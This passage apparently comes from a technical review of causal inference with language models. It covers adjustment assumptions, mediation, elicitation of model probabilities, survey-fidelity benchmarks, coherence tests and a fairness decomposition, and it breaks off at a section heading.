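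Im and colleagues tested the method in three settings. One was a 4 × 4 maze, where the confounder was the starting square, the action was a sequence of six moves, and the outcome was the remaining distance to the exit. The estimates were close to the truth for most of the 4,096 possible sequences, though a few errors were large, and the average error was slightly lower than that of a reinforcement-learning baseline. When the researchers fixed only the first four moves, their model was still accurate but the baseline was not. That comparison is somewhat unfair because the baseline learns the best remaining moves, while the question was about the moves people in the data would typically make.

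The chess test was to find which piece Black, with a king and a rook against a lone king, should move on each of the first two turns to win fastest on average. There are 223,660 valid starting positions. The researchers started with only 1,000 of them and had the model generate more, and the resulting estimates approached those based on the full set. Moving the rook on both turns gave the fastest average win.

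The third test used real abstracts of computer science papers. The question was whether including the word "theorem" raises a paper's chance of acceptance. Im and colleagues simulated the acceptance decisions so that they knew the true effect, and made acceptance depend on whether the title contained fashionable words such as "deep" or "neural", which also go with having a theorem or not. The models saw the abstract, which carries information about the title. The table gives the average effect among papers that do include "theorem":

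| | Weak confounding | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.028 |
| Unadjusted comparison | 0.065 | 0.097 | 0.160 |
| Causal-BERT, an earlier method | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 with adjustment | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.025 |
| The same without pre-training | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

With strong confounding, the unadjusted estimate is almost six times too large, while the adjusted GPT-2 estimate is off by about 10%. With weak confounding, the unadjusted estimate is the most accurate in the table, because adjustment adds errors. Pre-training also matters, because a network must be able to extract information from the abstracts to use them for adjustment.

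Im and colleagues assume that they know the whole causal diagram and observe every variable in it. They can intervene only on the beginning of an action sequence, because the model has to generate everything else from the text before it.

### What the adjustment takes for granted

The most basic assumption is a correct causal diagram. Severity, treatment and recovery all depend on one another in the hospital's records, and Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Position*, show that six diagrams fit three such variables equally well, one for each causal order. Even infinitely many records couldn't tell them apart, yet they give three different effects of treatment on recovery:

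- **+0.15** if severity comes first, then treatment, then recovery.
- **−0.12** if treatment comes first. Severity can't then confound the comparison, and the conditional difference is the total effect.
- **0** if recovery comes before treatment.

We reject most of these orders because we know what the words mean and when things happen. We need the same outside knowledge for a table extracted from stories. Okanović and colleagues, for example, take their diagram from a curated collection or have a language model propose one. In both cases they treat the diagram as an explicit assumption, and they warn that experts may have to correct one that a model proposes.

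Data can sometimes refute a diagram. A missing arrow often implies that two variables are independent once we hold certain others fixed. If region affects salary only through education, and nothing else connects them, stories about people with the same education should show no link between region and salary. A clear link would mean the diagram is wrong. The hospital diagram has no missing arrows, so we can't test it this way.

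The next assumption is that no unmeasured factor confounds the cause and the outcome. No one can tell from the data alone when this assumption fails. If the hospital lost its severity records, it would know only that the recovery rate was 0.58 among treated patients and 0.70 among untreated patients. Half the patients went untreated, and nobody knows how they would have done with treatment, so the recovery rate if everyone were treated could be anything from 0.29 to 0.79. By the same reasoning, the rate if no one were treated could be anything from 0.35 to 0.85. The effect of treatment on the recovery rate could therefore be anywhere between −0.56 and +0.44.

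In generated stories, the unmeasured confounder may be a detail that the model associates with both variables but never writes down. Because of user drift, choosing prompts at random doesn't remove this confounding from the world the stories portray. A few reassuring answers to negative control questions can't rule it out either.

*Positivity* requires every type of person to have some chance of receiving each treatment. If the doctors treated every severe case, the records would contain no untreated severe patients, and the recovery rate without treatment could be anything from 0.40 to 0.90. In real records, missing data shows up as an empty cell in the table, but a language model will normally return a probability for any combination we put in a prompt, even if nothing like it occurred in training. Some decoding settings also discard unlikely tokens, which can remove rare combinations from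 generated stories. Nearly empty cells and estimates that vary widely between models are warning signs. Positivity is especially hard to satisfy when the confounder is a long text, because almost no text occurs twice, so we rarely see the same text both with and without the treatment.

*Consistency* means that people who got a treatment on their own have the same outcome they would have had if someone had assigned it to them. The treatment must therefore be well defined. "Having a degree" might mean three years at a university or ten years of evening classes, and these could have different effects on salary. Changing a person's sex is even harder to define. If two wordings of the same change in a prompt produce different effects, the intervention may be too vague to have a single effect.

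Finally, the other mechanisms must stay fixed when we change one of them. We used this assumption when we deleted P(t | z) and kept the rest. It fails if, for example, patients stop following medical advice once treatment is compulsory. It also failed in the chess test, where White chose randomly among non-optimal moves in the training games but played optimally in the test games. Im and colleagues attribute the gap between their model's estimates and the truth to this change. More sampling couldn't close the gap, because the model had learned how games go against a weak opponent.

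A language model processes every variable with the same weights, and any word in a prompt can affect everything that follows, so changing one variable may also change how the model handles the others. One way to check for this is to compare stories in which people chose a treatment with stories in which somebody assigned it to them. Among people with the same recorded background, the outcome should have the same distribution in both.

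### Further assumptions for direct and indirect effects

Splitting an effect into direct and indirect parts requires knowing how the mediator affects the outcome, so the mediator and the outcome must have no unmeasured common cause. Randomising the original cause doesn't ensure this. Suppose neither a training course nor the certificate it leads to has any effect on getting a job. Motivated people, who are half the population, get a certificate with or without the course, while the others get one only if they take the course. Motivated people find jobs 60% of the time and the others 20% of the time. If we assign the course by coin flip, the certificate holders who didn't take it are all motivated, and 60% of them find jobs. Only half of the certificate holders who took it are motivated, so 40% find jobs. If we compared certificate holders without measuring motivation, we would wrongly conclude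 that the course has a direct effect of −20 percentage points.

Pearl notes that Baron and Kenny's influential 1986 article on mediation did not mention this problem, and that most researchers in psychology and the social sciences went on to ignore it. The problem also applies to generated stories. An experimenter can randomize the sex in each prompt, but the model then writes both the education and the salary, and an unstated family background could influence both.

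Measuring the common cause may not be enough if the original cause affects it. Suppose the course makes people more confident, and confidence helps them both to pass the certificate exam and to do well in job interviews. If we ignore confidence, it confounds the certificate and the job. If we hold it fixed, we remove part of the course's effect. A controlled direct effect avoids this dilemma, because we can give everyone the same certificate status while letting confidence respond to the course. With c for confidence, x for the course and m for the certificate,

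P(y | do(x, m)) = Σ P(y | x, c, m) P(c | x), summed over c.

There is no general formula of this kind for natural effects. They require the outcome a person would have if they took the course but had the certificate status they would have had without it. This outcome depends on the person's confidence *with* the course and, through the certificate status, on their confidence *without* it, and nobody observes both levels of confidence in the same person.

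We can detect the problem in stories by checking whether the supposed confounder changes with the cause. In the salary stories, sex affects education, and education affects both employment and salary, so employment alone is a poor choice of mediator. A common solution is to treat education and employment together as the mediator, although this changes the question slightly. Okanović and colleagues use a related rule to choose which pathways to leave in place. If a chosen variable has a direct cause that sex affects, they include that cause too. They describe this rule as sufficient for identifying the effects, though stronger assumptions could sometimes replace it.

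Natural effects also need *cross-world independence*, an assumption about how a person's outcomes in one hypothetical world relate to their mediator in another. Suppose half of all people would find a job after the course only if they had a certificate, and the other half only if they didn't, perhaps because a certificate makes them look overqualified. Without the course, half of all people would have a certificate. An experiment that assigned both the course and the certificate would find that 50% of people got a job after the course, whether or not they were assigned a certificate.

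The natural direct effect requires the job rate if everyone took the course but kept the certificate status they would have had without it. If the people who need a certificate are exactly the people who would have one anyway, that rate is 100%. If they are exactly the people who wouldn't, it is 0%. The experiment would look the same in both cases. Cross-world independence excludes both possibilities by assuming that, among people with the same measured background w, certificate status without the course carries no information about how they would do with the course and any given certificate status. In symbols, Y(1, m) is independent of M(0) given w. The mixed quantity then becomes

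E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ E[Y(1, m) | w] P(M(0) = m | w) P(w), summed over m and w,

which is 50% here if there is no background to adjust for. Each factor on the right belongs to a single world, so an experiment can estimate it. Controlled direct effects never mix worlds and don't need this assumption. Pearl stresses that no experimental design can guarantee it, so it must hold naturally in the population.

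The effects therefore differ in what they require:

| | Total effect | Controlled direct effect | Natural effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unmeasured confounding of cause and outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No unmeasured confounding of mediator and outcome | No | Yes | Yes |
| No mediator–outcome confounder that the cause affects | No | No | Yes, in general |
| Cross-world independence | No | No | Yes |

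An analyst can sometimes adjust each relationship for the variables that confound it, rather than adjust every relationship for the same list. In Pearl's school example, reading skill affects homework and exam scores, family background affects enrolment and homework, and intelligence affects enrolment and scores, so each relationship has a different confounder. In some of Pearl's diagrams, an analyst can estimate natural effects with separate adjustments even though adjusting for everything at once would introduce bias.

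With a language model, we can construct the mixed case by generating a mediator under one cause and pasting it into a prompt with the other, but only if the combination makes sense as text. In *Beyond Surface Structure*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of a question's meaning on a model's answer from the effect of its wording. Masking a number in "What is 50 times 20?" changes both. The mixed case would need the wording with the missing number but the meaning of the original question, and no such question exists. As an approximation, they masked an unimportant word, as in "What [mask] 50 times 20?". They state that positivity and the other standard assumptions hold, but that is hard to accept for the original mixed quantity, because the combination it requires can never occur. Their measure is the share of correct answers that change when the meaning changes, minus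 the share that change under a similar edit that preserves the meaning. This is a useful comparison of two kinds of edit, but it equals the direct effect only if the approximation is good.

### Imposing a diagram on a language model

One can force the generation process to follow a diagram instead of asking whether a model's stories satisfy it. The gym-and-marathon experiment did this with a *sequence-driven structural causal model*. The user supplies a diagram, an ordering of the variables consistent with the diagram, and a list of phrases for each variable. The language model supplies the probability of each phrase, given only the text of the variable's direct causes. Bynum and Cho rescale these probabilities so that they sum to one for each variable, and a program draws a phrase according to them.

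For example, if a model gives "to the gym" probability 0.003 and "for a run outside" probability 0.001, the program chooses the gym 75% of the time and the run 25% of the time. To intervene on a variable, the program writes in the chosen value and generates the later variables the same way as before. For a counterfactual, it also keeps the original values of the background variables and of everything the intervention can't affect.

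Many of the assumptions now hold by construction. If the diagram has no arrow from A to B, the text of A never appears in the prompt for B. Each variable gets its own call to the model, so changing one mechanism can't change another. Sampling from one frozen model also prevents the model itself, a possible common cause of all the variables, from creating correlations between them, because a common cause has to vary to do so and the weights are the same in every sample. This is a more serious concern when data are pooled from several models.

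The researchers' main example has 14 variables about breast cancer patients. The cause is the level of PD-L1, a protein found on tumour cells, and the outcome is the choice of therapy. Since language models are sensitive to wording, the researchers prepared ten phrasings of each variable. They built 50 versions of the example with randomly chosen phrasings and generated 20 datasets of 1,000 patients from each.

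The true effects in this data from a language model are known, so researchers can use the data to test statistical methods. When Bynum and Cho hid age, medical conditions, medication and menopausal status from the methods, the resulting unmeasured confounding made estimates of the average effect much worse. No method did well at estimating how the effect varied between patients.

Bynum and Cho also compared the effects implied by two models. For one therapy plan, a higher PD-L1 level made no difference on average under GPT-2, but always made the plan more likely under Llama-3-8b, a 2024 model from Meta. They compare the exercise to reverse engineering clinicians' decisions from the training text. That reading also assumes that the model's probabilities match the clinicians' behaviour, which can't be true of both models here. The method establishes the effect only in a world made from a particular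 diagram, set of phrases and model. The same model might not follow that diagram when it generates text freely.

### Questions that run against causal order

A user can give a language model the causes and ask for the effects, or do the reverse. Okanović and colleagues call a query *topological* if the supplied variables come before the requested ones in the causal diagram. An example is giving sex and age and asking for education, employment and salary. If age accounts for all confounding between sex and the later variables, conditioning and intervention agree:

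P(education, employment, salary | sex, age) = P(education, employment, salary | do(sex), age).

Asking for the sex of a person with a given salary is non-topological, and its answer is a prediction with no causal interpretation. Suppose a model portrays equal numbers of men and women of a certain age, and 30% of the men and 15% of the women earn more than $80,000. By Bayes' rule, the probability that such a high earner is a man is

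(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 2/3.

If somebody gave everyone a salary above $80,000, half of the high earners would be men. The rise from 1/2 to 2/3 occurs because sex affects salary, which makes a high salary evidence about a person's sex. Okanović and colleagues prove more generally that if sex no longer affects education, employment or salary in the population model, these variables give no further information about sex among people of the same age.

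Prompts that mix causes and effects are easier to misread. Suppose we state a person's sex, age and salary and ask for their education. Changing "man" to "woman" can change the model's answer even if sex has no effect on education, because salary is a common effect of both and holding it fixed creates a link between them. For example, if women earn less than men with the same education, a woman on a given salary will tend to have more education than a man on that salary, and the model could correctly predict this difference.

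The definition depends on which variables the user supplies, not on the order of the words in the prompt. But when we intervene by sampling, the order in which the model writes the variables does matter. If it writes a person's salary before their education, forcing it to write "PhD" can't change the salary it has already written.

### Does ordinary probability suffice?

Judea Pearl has argued for decades that statistics lacks the language for causal questions and needs additional notation such as do(x). The statistician Andrew Gelman has called it "baffling" that Pearl and his colleagues complicate statistical problems with causal structure. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that probability is enough, provided one writes down a joint distribution over every situation of interest, including hypothetical ones.

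They illustrate this with a survey of people who took aspirin. Z is how bad the headache was at first, T is the dose, and Y is how long the headache lasted:

T = Zᵃ × noise, and Y = Zᵇ / Tᶜ × noise.

When a and b are positive, people with worse headaches take more aspirin and also suffer for longer. The data can therefore show headaches lasting longer at higher doses, even when c is positive and aspirin works.

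To find the effect of a dose t*, they add a second set of variables, Z*, T* and Y*, for a world in which someone assigns the dose. They assume that initial severity has the same distribution in both worlds and that the body responds to aspirin in the same way, but that T* doesn't depend on Z*. Ordinary probability then gives an average duration proportional to (t*)⁻ᶜ, which falls as the dose rises. This calculation is back-door adjustment, although it never uses do(x). The assumption that the body responds in the same way plays the same role as fixed mechanisms in Pearl's approach.

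The dispute is therefore largely about words, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues say. Pearl's claim is correct if "statistical" means describing associations among the observed variables. If the term covers any probability model, even one of a world nobody has observed, then statistics is sufficient. Both sides agree that an analyst must assume something about how the data arose and what an intervention would change, and that an unrecorded confounder can make the answer wrong. Mlodozeniec and colleagues would keep causal diagrams as a convenient shorthand, but they prefer to write out both the observed world and the world under intervention so that the assumptions connecting them are visible.

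A language model learns the distribution of only one of these worlds, so someone has to specify the other and say which mechanisms the two share.

The two traditions still differ in practice on how they handle effects that the data can't determine. Pearl's methods include algorithms that use a diagram to check whether the data determine an effect uniquely. A Bayesian, who starts from a prior distribution over the unknowns, can compute an answer either way. For the hospital that lost its severity records, the answer would be a distribution over effects between −0.56 and +0.44. More records would locate the ends of that range more precisely, but the distribution inside it would still depend on the prior.

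## Eliciting the learned distribution and checking it against data

The adjustment formulas use probabilities such as P(recovery | treated, mild) as inputs. A hospital can calculate these from its records. With a language model, we have to obtain them through prompts, and different ways of asking the same model can produce very different numbers.

### Three ways to ask

Suppose we want to know what share of 16-year-olds in the US have ever used marijuana. Plečko and colleagues ask a language model "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?", offer the answers "A. yes" and "B. no", and read the probability of each letter as the next token. In their example, A has probability 0.01 and B has 0.03. The remaining 0.96 is on tokens that don't answer the question, so they drop it and rescale, which gives 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03) = 25% for "yes" and 75% for "no".

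Models may favour certain letters or positions whatever the answers are, so Plečko and colleagues repeat the question with the answers in every possible order and average the results. If "yes" got 25% when it came first, as in the example, and 35% when it came second, the final estimate would be 30%. Five answers have 120 orders, and for longer lists they try 120 random ones. There is no sampling error, because the software reads the probabilities from the network instead of estimating them. A full run of 169 such tasks took less than an hour per model. But the method needs access to next-token probabilities, which developers of closed models often withhold. The rescaling can also hide how often the model would fail to answer the question. Letters with probabilities 0.24 and 0.72 would give the same 25% and 75% as the example, even though the model would almost always answer with those probabilities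 and would usually write something else in the example.

Another way is to ask the model for the probability itself. Plečko and colleagues offer 22 answers: 0%, twenty bands of five percentage points, and 100%. They take the answer whose letter the model gives the highest probability and use the midpoint of its band, so "0%–5%" counts as 2.5%. This takes one query per number and has no sampling error either, but it rounds by up to 2.5 points. Rounding hardly matters for home ownership, but if the true rate of heroin use in a group is 0.5%, the smallest positive answer is five times the true rate.

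Repeated sampling works with any model. We ask the same question many times and count the answers, or request many stories and have an annotator extract the variables. With 100 samples, the 95% confidence interval can extend 10 percentage points on either side of the estimate, and reducing that to one point takes about 9,600 samples. We need that many for every group we want to describe. Plečko and colleagues considered even 100 samples per question too expensive for closed models and used stated probabilities for those models instead.

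In his later study of bias, Plečko used ten models with freely downloadable weights and samples of 8,192 people from each of three surveys. The computation took under 72 hours on four data-centre chips. A sample of that size gives an overall share to within about one percentage point, but the margin of error for a group with only 100 stories is again 10 points.

The annotator makes errors that generating more stories can't remove. When a person checked 140 pairs of a story and a variable, the story didn't determine the variable's value in 4.9% of them, and the annotator agreed with the person on 96.4% of the rest. If an annotator misread a yes-or-no trait 3.6% of the time, whether the true answer was yes or no, a true share of 10% would come out as 12.9%. But each story supplies all the variables at once, so we learn how they are related as well as how common each one is.

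### Words, answers and events

These methods could disagree even with no measurement error, because they don't all measure the same thing. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) distinguishes three probabilities that researchers often treat as one. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time.

- **The probability of a word** is how often text about the toss continues with "heads". It depends on how people write, and models lean towards "heads" even when the prompt describes a fair coin.
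- **The probability of an answer** is how often a model should reply "heads" when we ask it to predict the toss. If it always replies "heads", it is right 60% of the time. If it replies "heads" only 60% of the time, it is right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. The ideal probability is therefore 1.
- **The probability of the event** is 0.6.

Word probabilities match event probabilities only if people report events faithfully and as often as they happen. Wagner and Abend mention a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people rarely say that a banana is yellow.

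Word and answer probabilities can differ even when the question is purely about language. After "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match its frequency in similar text. When a prompt instead quotes these words and asks which word is most likely to come next, "are" should get a probability close to 1 if it is the most common continuation. Hu and Levy compared such prompts in 2023, expecting a perfect model to give the same probabilities in both cases. Wagner and Abend object that the prompts set different tasks, so the gap isn't evidence of a defect.

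The same objection applies to the marijuana question. If most 16-year-olds have never used marijuana, the best prediction for any one of them is "no". A model that had learned the exact share but always gave the best prediction would assign "yes" a probability of 0%. Training on human preferences shifts models toward this behavior because it rewards single answers, although developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original distribution.

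Wagner and Abend therefore recommend asking the model to state probabilities. If we ask for the chance of heads, "60%" is the most accurate answer, so answering accurately doesn't require exaggeration. They concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance don't happen 70% of the time. They attribute such errors to the model's knowledge or reasoning, which further training can improve, whereas more knowledge would not turn an answer probability into an event probability.

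This is a good argument when the question is about the real world. But if the question is about the world portrayed in a model's stories, the target is the frequencies in those stories, which sampling measures directly. A model could give the correct share of men among nurses and still generate stories in which every nurse is a woman.

### Comparing the numbers with US surveys

In 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that humanity had found a universal way to approximate distributions. Plečko and colleagues contrast this with a classical result by Charles Stone. When we estimate a smooth relationship from n examples with d inputs each, the error shrinks only as fast as n^(−1/(2+d)). Halving the error takes 8 times as much data with one input and 128 times as much with five.

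A benchmark built from ten large US datasets tests how language models do in practice. The datasets cover subjects including income, health, drug use, household finances, political views and arrests. In 75 of the 169 tasks, called low-dimensional, the model has to give the distribution of one variable for each value of another, such as salary by sex. In the other 94, called high-dimensional, it has to give the rate of a yes-or-no trait for combinations of two to five variables, such as diabetes by age, sex and income.

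Let P be the survey's distribution and Q the model's. The distance between them is

D = Σ P(x) Σ |P(y | x) − Q(y | x)|,

where the inner sum is over answers y and the outer sum is over groups x. This is an L1 distance, which adds up absolute differences. The score is

100 × (1 − D / D₀),

or zero if that is negative. D₀ is the distance between the survey and a baseline that gives every answer the same probability. The high-dimensional tasks have another baseline, which gives everyone the answer that is more common overall with 100% certainty, and D₀ is the smaller of the two distances. A model gets full marks if its distribution is statistically indistinguishable from the survey's.

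The best average scores among open-weight models were:

| | Low-dimensional tasks | High-dimensional tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities | 22 | 17 |
| Stated probabilities | 41 | 33 |

The advantage of stated probabilities fits Wagner and Abend's argument. On a high-dimensional task about a trait that less than half of every group has, a model that always gave the best prediction would score exactly zero. But the stated probabilities are poor too, so asking for the wrong quantity can't fully explain the poor results.

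Plečko and colleagues also tested two closed OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, on 63 of the high-dimensional tasks. They scored higher than the open-weight models, but a baseline that simply gives every group the overall rate of each trait averaged 46. Plečko and colleagues note that every model they tested would score close to zero if this baseline defined the zero point.

This comparison is a little harsh, because the baseline takes its overall rate from the survey itself. Nor does a score below 46 mean that a model knows nothing about how groups differ. Suppose 20% of younger people and 40% of older people have some trait, and the two groups are equally large:

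| | Younger | Older | Difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 100 |
| Overall rate for everyone | 30% | 30% | 0 | 50 |
| Model that is 10 points too high | 30% | 50% | 20 points | 50 |

The model has the difference between the groups exactly right, yet it scores no better than a baseline that has no difference at all.

Plečko and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 access to web search for 11 tasks on which it had scored zero, and it scored zero again on all of them. Scores were only slightly lower on the 118 tasks that mention sex or race, so caution about sensitive subjects isn't the main cause of the low scores. Instruction tuning doesn't explain them either, because the tuned models did at least as well as the original versions on the high-dimensional tasks.

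They also tried teaching two small models, LLaMA3 8B and Mistral 7B, the right frequencies. For each of two surveys, a third model wrote 2,500 stories about people drawn from the data, and the researchers trained the small models on these stories. On the drug-use survey, the stated probabilities improved on 6 of the 10 low-dimensional tasks for LLaMA3 and on 3 for Mistral, but on none of the 33 high-dimensional ones. Answer probabilities barely improved. On the health survey, some scores rose and others fell. The researchers trained the models on stories but tested them on questions, which makes these results weaker evidence than they seem. The models may have learned to write stories with the right frequencies without being able to use those frequencies in answers.

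All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Two comparisons from autumn 2026 also found large errors, but they use different data and measures, so they don't show how much the benchmark scores would have risen with newer models. In *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026), predictions for six questions about a whole population missed the survey's figures by 1.9 to 23.5 percentage points. The error was 2 points for medical debt, but the model overestimated the share of people with a retirement account by 13.3 points, and a user could not have told from the questions which answer to trust.

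*Population Fidelity* (2026) compared models with a baseline that predicts the survey's average distribution in every case. The models were more accurate in only 7 of 164 combinations, and their median error was 56% larger than the baseline's. The models beat the baseline in 134 of the 164 combinations on a separate score for structure, where the baseline gets zero. Models often seem to capture some of the pattern in a survey while getting the levels wrong, like the model in the invented example.

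### From wrong frequencies to wrong effects

Plečko and colleagues conclude from the low scores, in their abstract, that the models' knowledge of interventions and counterfactuals is limited too. This goes further than their corollary to the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which establishes only that a model's causal inferences are not guaranteed to be valid when its distribution differs from the true one.

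The corollary doesn't justify that step, because wrong frequencies can still give the right effect. Take the hospital where half the cases are mild, and imagine two models that know this but have learned slightly wrong recovery rates:

| | Mild, treated | Mild, untreated | Severe, treated | Severe, untreated | Adjusted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | +0.15 |
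| Model A | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.25 | +0.15 |
| Model B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.35 | +0.05 |

Every rate is off by five points in both models, so they would get the same benchmark score on them. Yet model A implies exactly the right effect because its errors cancel, while model B implies an effect a third as large. Either model could also be completely wrong about which patients doctors treat without changing the effect it implies, because back-door adjustment doesn't use that information.

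Low scores are also mostly irrelevant to effects that a model repeats from its training text and to questions about the portrayed world.

The low scores do matter to anyone who wants to calculate real-world effects from a model's probabilities. One common method, inverse probability weighting, weights each treated person by 1 divided by the probability of treatment in their group. If 5% of a group gets the treatment but the model's probability is 10%, each treated person in that group has a weight of 10 instead of 20, so the group counts for half as much as it should.

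Plečko and colleagues also question recent work that uses such models to improve causal inference. Randomised trials can be an exception, because the experimenter knows the probability of treatment. A suitable analysis can then use a model's predictions only to reduce noise, so bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

### Do the answers fit together?

We can check some of a model's answers without any survey. If a model gives the overall probability of a disease, the probability for patients with and without some symptom, and the share of patients who have the symptom, then the overall figure must equal the weighted average of the other two:

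P(disease) = P(disease | symptom) P(symptom) + P(disease | no symptom) P(no symptom).

Suppose the model gives a probability of 50% with the symptom and 20% without it, and gives 25% as the share of patients who have the symptom. The overall probability must then be 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 27.5%. If the model gives 35%, at least one of the four numbers is wrong. If it gives 60%, changing the share of patients with the symptom can't fix the conflict, because a weighted average of 50% and 20% can't exceed 50%.

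In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning effort. For comparison, they trained random forests, which average many decision trees, to predict each of the same quantities separately. The forests' predictions didn't fit together perfectly either, but the language models' errors were typically much larger. No language model was consistently the most coherent.

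Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. For example, a model that answered 50% to every question about the disease would pass the test. Yamin and colleagues therefore also tested whether the stated probabilities account for the models' decisions. In a separate prompt, they gave the model the same patient and asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or decline to decide. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about the patient, knowing the decision too shouldn't improve a prediction of whether the patient is ill. But if a model gives 30% for two groups of patients, diagnoses the disease only in one, and that group turns out to be ill more often, then its decisions used information that its stated probability left out.

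A statistical test found such extra information in all 16 pairings of a model and a task. Knowing the decision reduced the error in predicting the true condition by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, but by only 5% or 6% for the others. In most pairings, higher stated probabilities went with decisions better suited to sicker patients. The stated probabilities are therefore informative but incomplete, at least for these models. Models that did well on this test weren't necessarily coherent in the other sense, so neither test can replace the other.

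### Why separate prompts may not share a distribution

A language model's answers can contradict each other even though the model always defines a valid distribution over text. Each prompt is a different string, and the next-token probabilities after one prompt place no mathematical constraint on those after another. The answers have to be consistent only when we read them as facts about a single population.

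Suppose we ask a model what share of adults have a degree and get 40%, then ask what share of graduates and non-graduates earn a high salary and get 50% and 10%. These answers imply that 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 26% of adults are high earners, and that 0.20 / 0.26 = 77% of high earners have a degree. If we ask for that last share directly and get 50%, no joint distribution of education and salary fits all four answers. We could drop any one answer and find a distribution that fits the other three, but the distribution would depend on which answer we dropped.

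For causal estimates, this means that two correct formulas can give different results. For the hospital, weighting gives the recovery rate under treatment as

Σ P(z, treated, recovered) / P(treated | z), summed over severity z.

With the hospital's own numbers, this is 0.09 / 0.2 + 0.20 / 0.8 = 0.70, the same as back-door adjustment gives. Now suppose we get every number from a model, and the only error is in its answer to a separate prompt, which gives the share of mild cases that receive treatment as 30% instead of 20%. With the same formulas and causal diagram, the rate under treatment falls to 0.55 and the rate without treatment rises to 0.61, so the treatment now appears to reduce recovery by 6 points. Back-door adjustment still gives an increase of 15 points because it doesn't use the wrong number.

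The simplest remedy is to take everything from one prompt. If each story contains severity, treatment and recovery, the stories form a sample from a single joint distribution, and any frequencies we count in them will be consistent with one another. Frequencies from different prompts need not be. Plečko's study of bias, for example, uses some prompts that leave education and income for the model to fill in and others that supply them. Treating both as one structural model assumes that people with the same background, education and income smoke marijuana equally often in both sets of stories, which anyone with the stories can check.

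Another remedy is to ask only for the numbers needed to define a joint distribution. Wagner and Abend suggest having a language model specify a formal model, such as a Bayesian network, which combines a diagram with a table of probabilities for each variable. For the hospital, seven numbers are enough: the share of mild cases, the treatment rate for each severity, and the four recovery rates. Any seven values between 0 and 1 define a valid distribution, so a mistake in them won't show up as a contradiction. It therefore helps to ask at least one more question as a check, such as the overall recovery rate, which should be 0.64 if the seven numbers match the hospital's records.

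## Splitting a group disparity into direct, indirect and spurious effects

Suppose 43% of the men in a model's stories have a low salary, compared with 52% of the women. The model might give women lower salaries than men with the same education, give them a different education, or portray women who are younger than the men. Plečko's method separates these explanations and compares each with its counterpart in a real survey.

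### The standard fairness model

The method assumes a causal diagram, the *standard fairness model*, with four kinds of variable:

- **X** is the protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law restricts discrimination.
- **Z** is the set of confounders, such as age. They are associated with X, but X doesn't affect them.
- **W** is the set of mediators, such as education and income.
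- **Y** is the outcome.

X and Z both affect W, and all three affect Y. To split the gap, we start with one group and switch to the other in three steps. In an invented example, the chance of a low salary starts at 20% and rises by 10 percentage points for women, 20 for young people and 30 for people without a degree. Among men, 40% are young and 50% have no degree. Among women, 50% are young and 40% have no degree, whatever their age.

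| Salary rule | Education | Age | Low salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's | Men's | Men's | 43% |
| Women's | Men's | Men's | 53% |
| Women's | Women's | Men's | 50% |
| Women's | Women's | Women's | 52% |

The direct effect is the first change, +10 points. The indirect effect is −3 points because the women have more education. The spurious effect is +2 points because the women are younger, which isn't a result of their sex. The three add up to the gap of 9 points, which is smaller than the direct effect alone.

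Every row of the table is a case of one formula:

Σ P(y | x_y, z, w) P(w | x_w, z) P(z | x_z), summed over z and w.

The three subscripted x's are the groups in the table's first three columns. In the second row, x_y is "woman" and the other two are "man", so the row describes men who keep their own ages and education but have their salaries set by the women's rule. This reading requires the assumptions for natural effects, including cross-world independence.

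The signs need care. Plečko defines the indirect and spurious effects for the reverse change, from the second group to the first, so his theorem reads

gap = direct − indirect − spurious.

When he reports results, he flips the last two signs so that the three effects add up, as they do in the table. A positive number then always means the effect makes the outcome more common in the second group (women or minorities in his study). His outcomes are marijuana use, diabetes and low income, so he calls a positive effect a disadvantage.

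### Switches between the survey and the model

A common test for bias changes only the name on a résumé. This can measure a direct effect, but it misses any differences that a model would write into the résumé itself. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) studied such differences in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*. According to the Science News article *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*, they had ChatGPT write résumés for 54 occupations under 16 female and 16 male names, and then score them. The women's résumés described younger and less experienced people, and ChatGPT gave these résumés lower scores. Yet US Census data show no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce.

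To capture such differences, Plečko gives each factor in the formula a switch, which takes it either from the survey or from the language model. With all three switches on "survey", the formula gives the real disparity. With all three on "model", it gives the disparity in the portrayed world. He generates three datasets to move from one to the other:

| Dataset | Taken from the survey | Written by the model |
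|---|---|---|
| Survey | X, Z, W, Y | Nothing |
| Outcome replaced | X, Z, W | Y |
| Mediators replaced too | X, Z | W, Y |
| Everything replaced | Nothing | X, Z, W, Y |

For the marijuana survey, the prompt for the first generated dataset gives a real person's race, sex, age, education and income, and the model generates only whether that person smokes marijuana every month. In the next dataset, the model also generates education and income. The prompt for the last dataset mentions only the population, adults living in the United States in 2023.

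Plečko's decomposition theorem follows from adding and subtracting the intermediate values. The difference between the model's gap and the survey's gap is the sum of the changes in the direct, indirect and spurious effects. Each change is the sum of the changes at the three replacements, so there are nine numbers for each model and survey. For an ordinary credit score, which replaces only the outcome mechanism, six of the nine are zero.

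### Results for ten models

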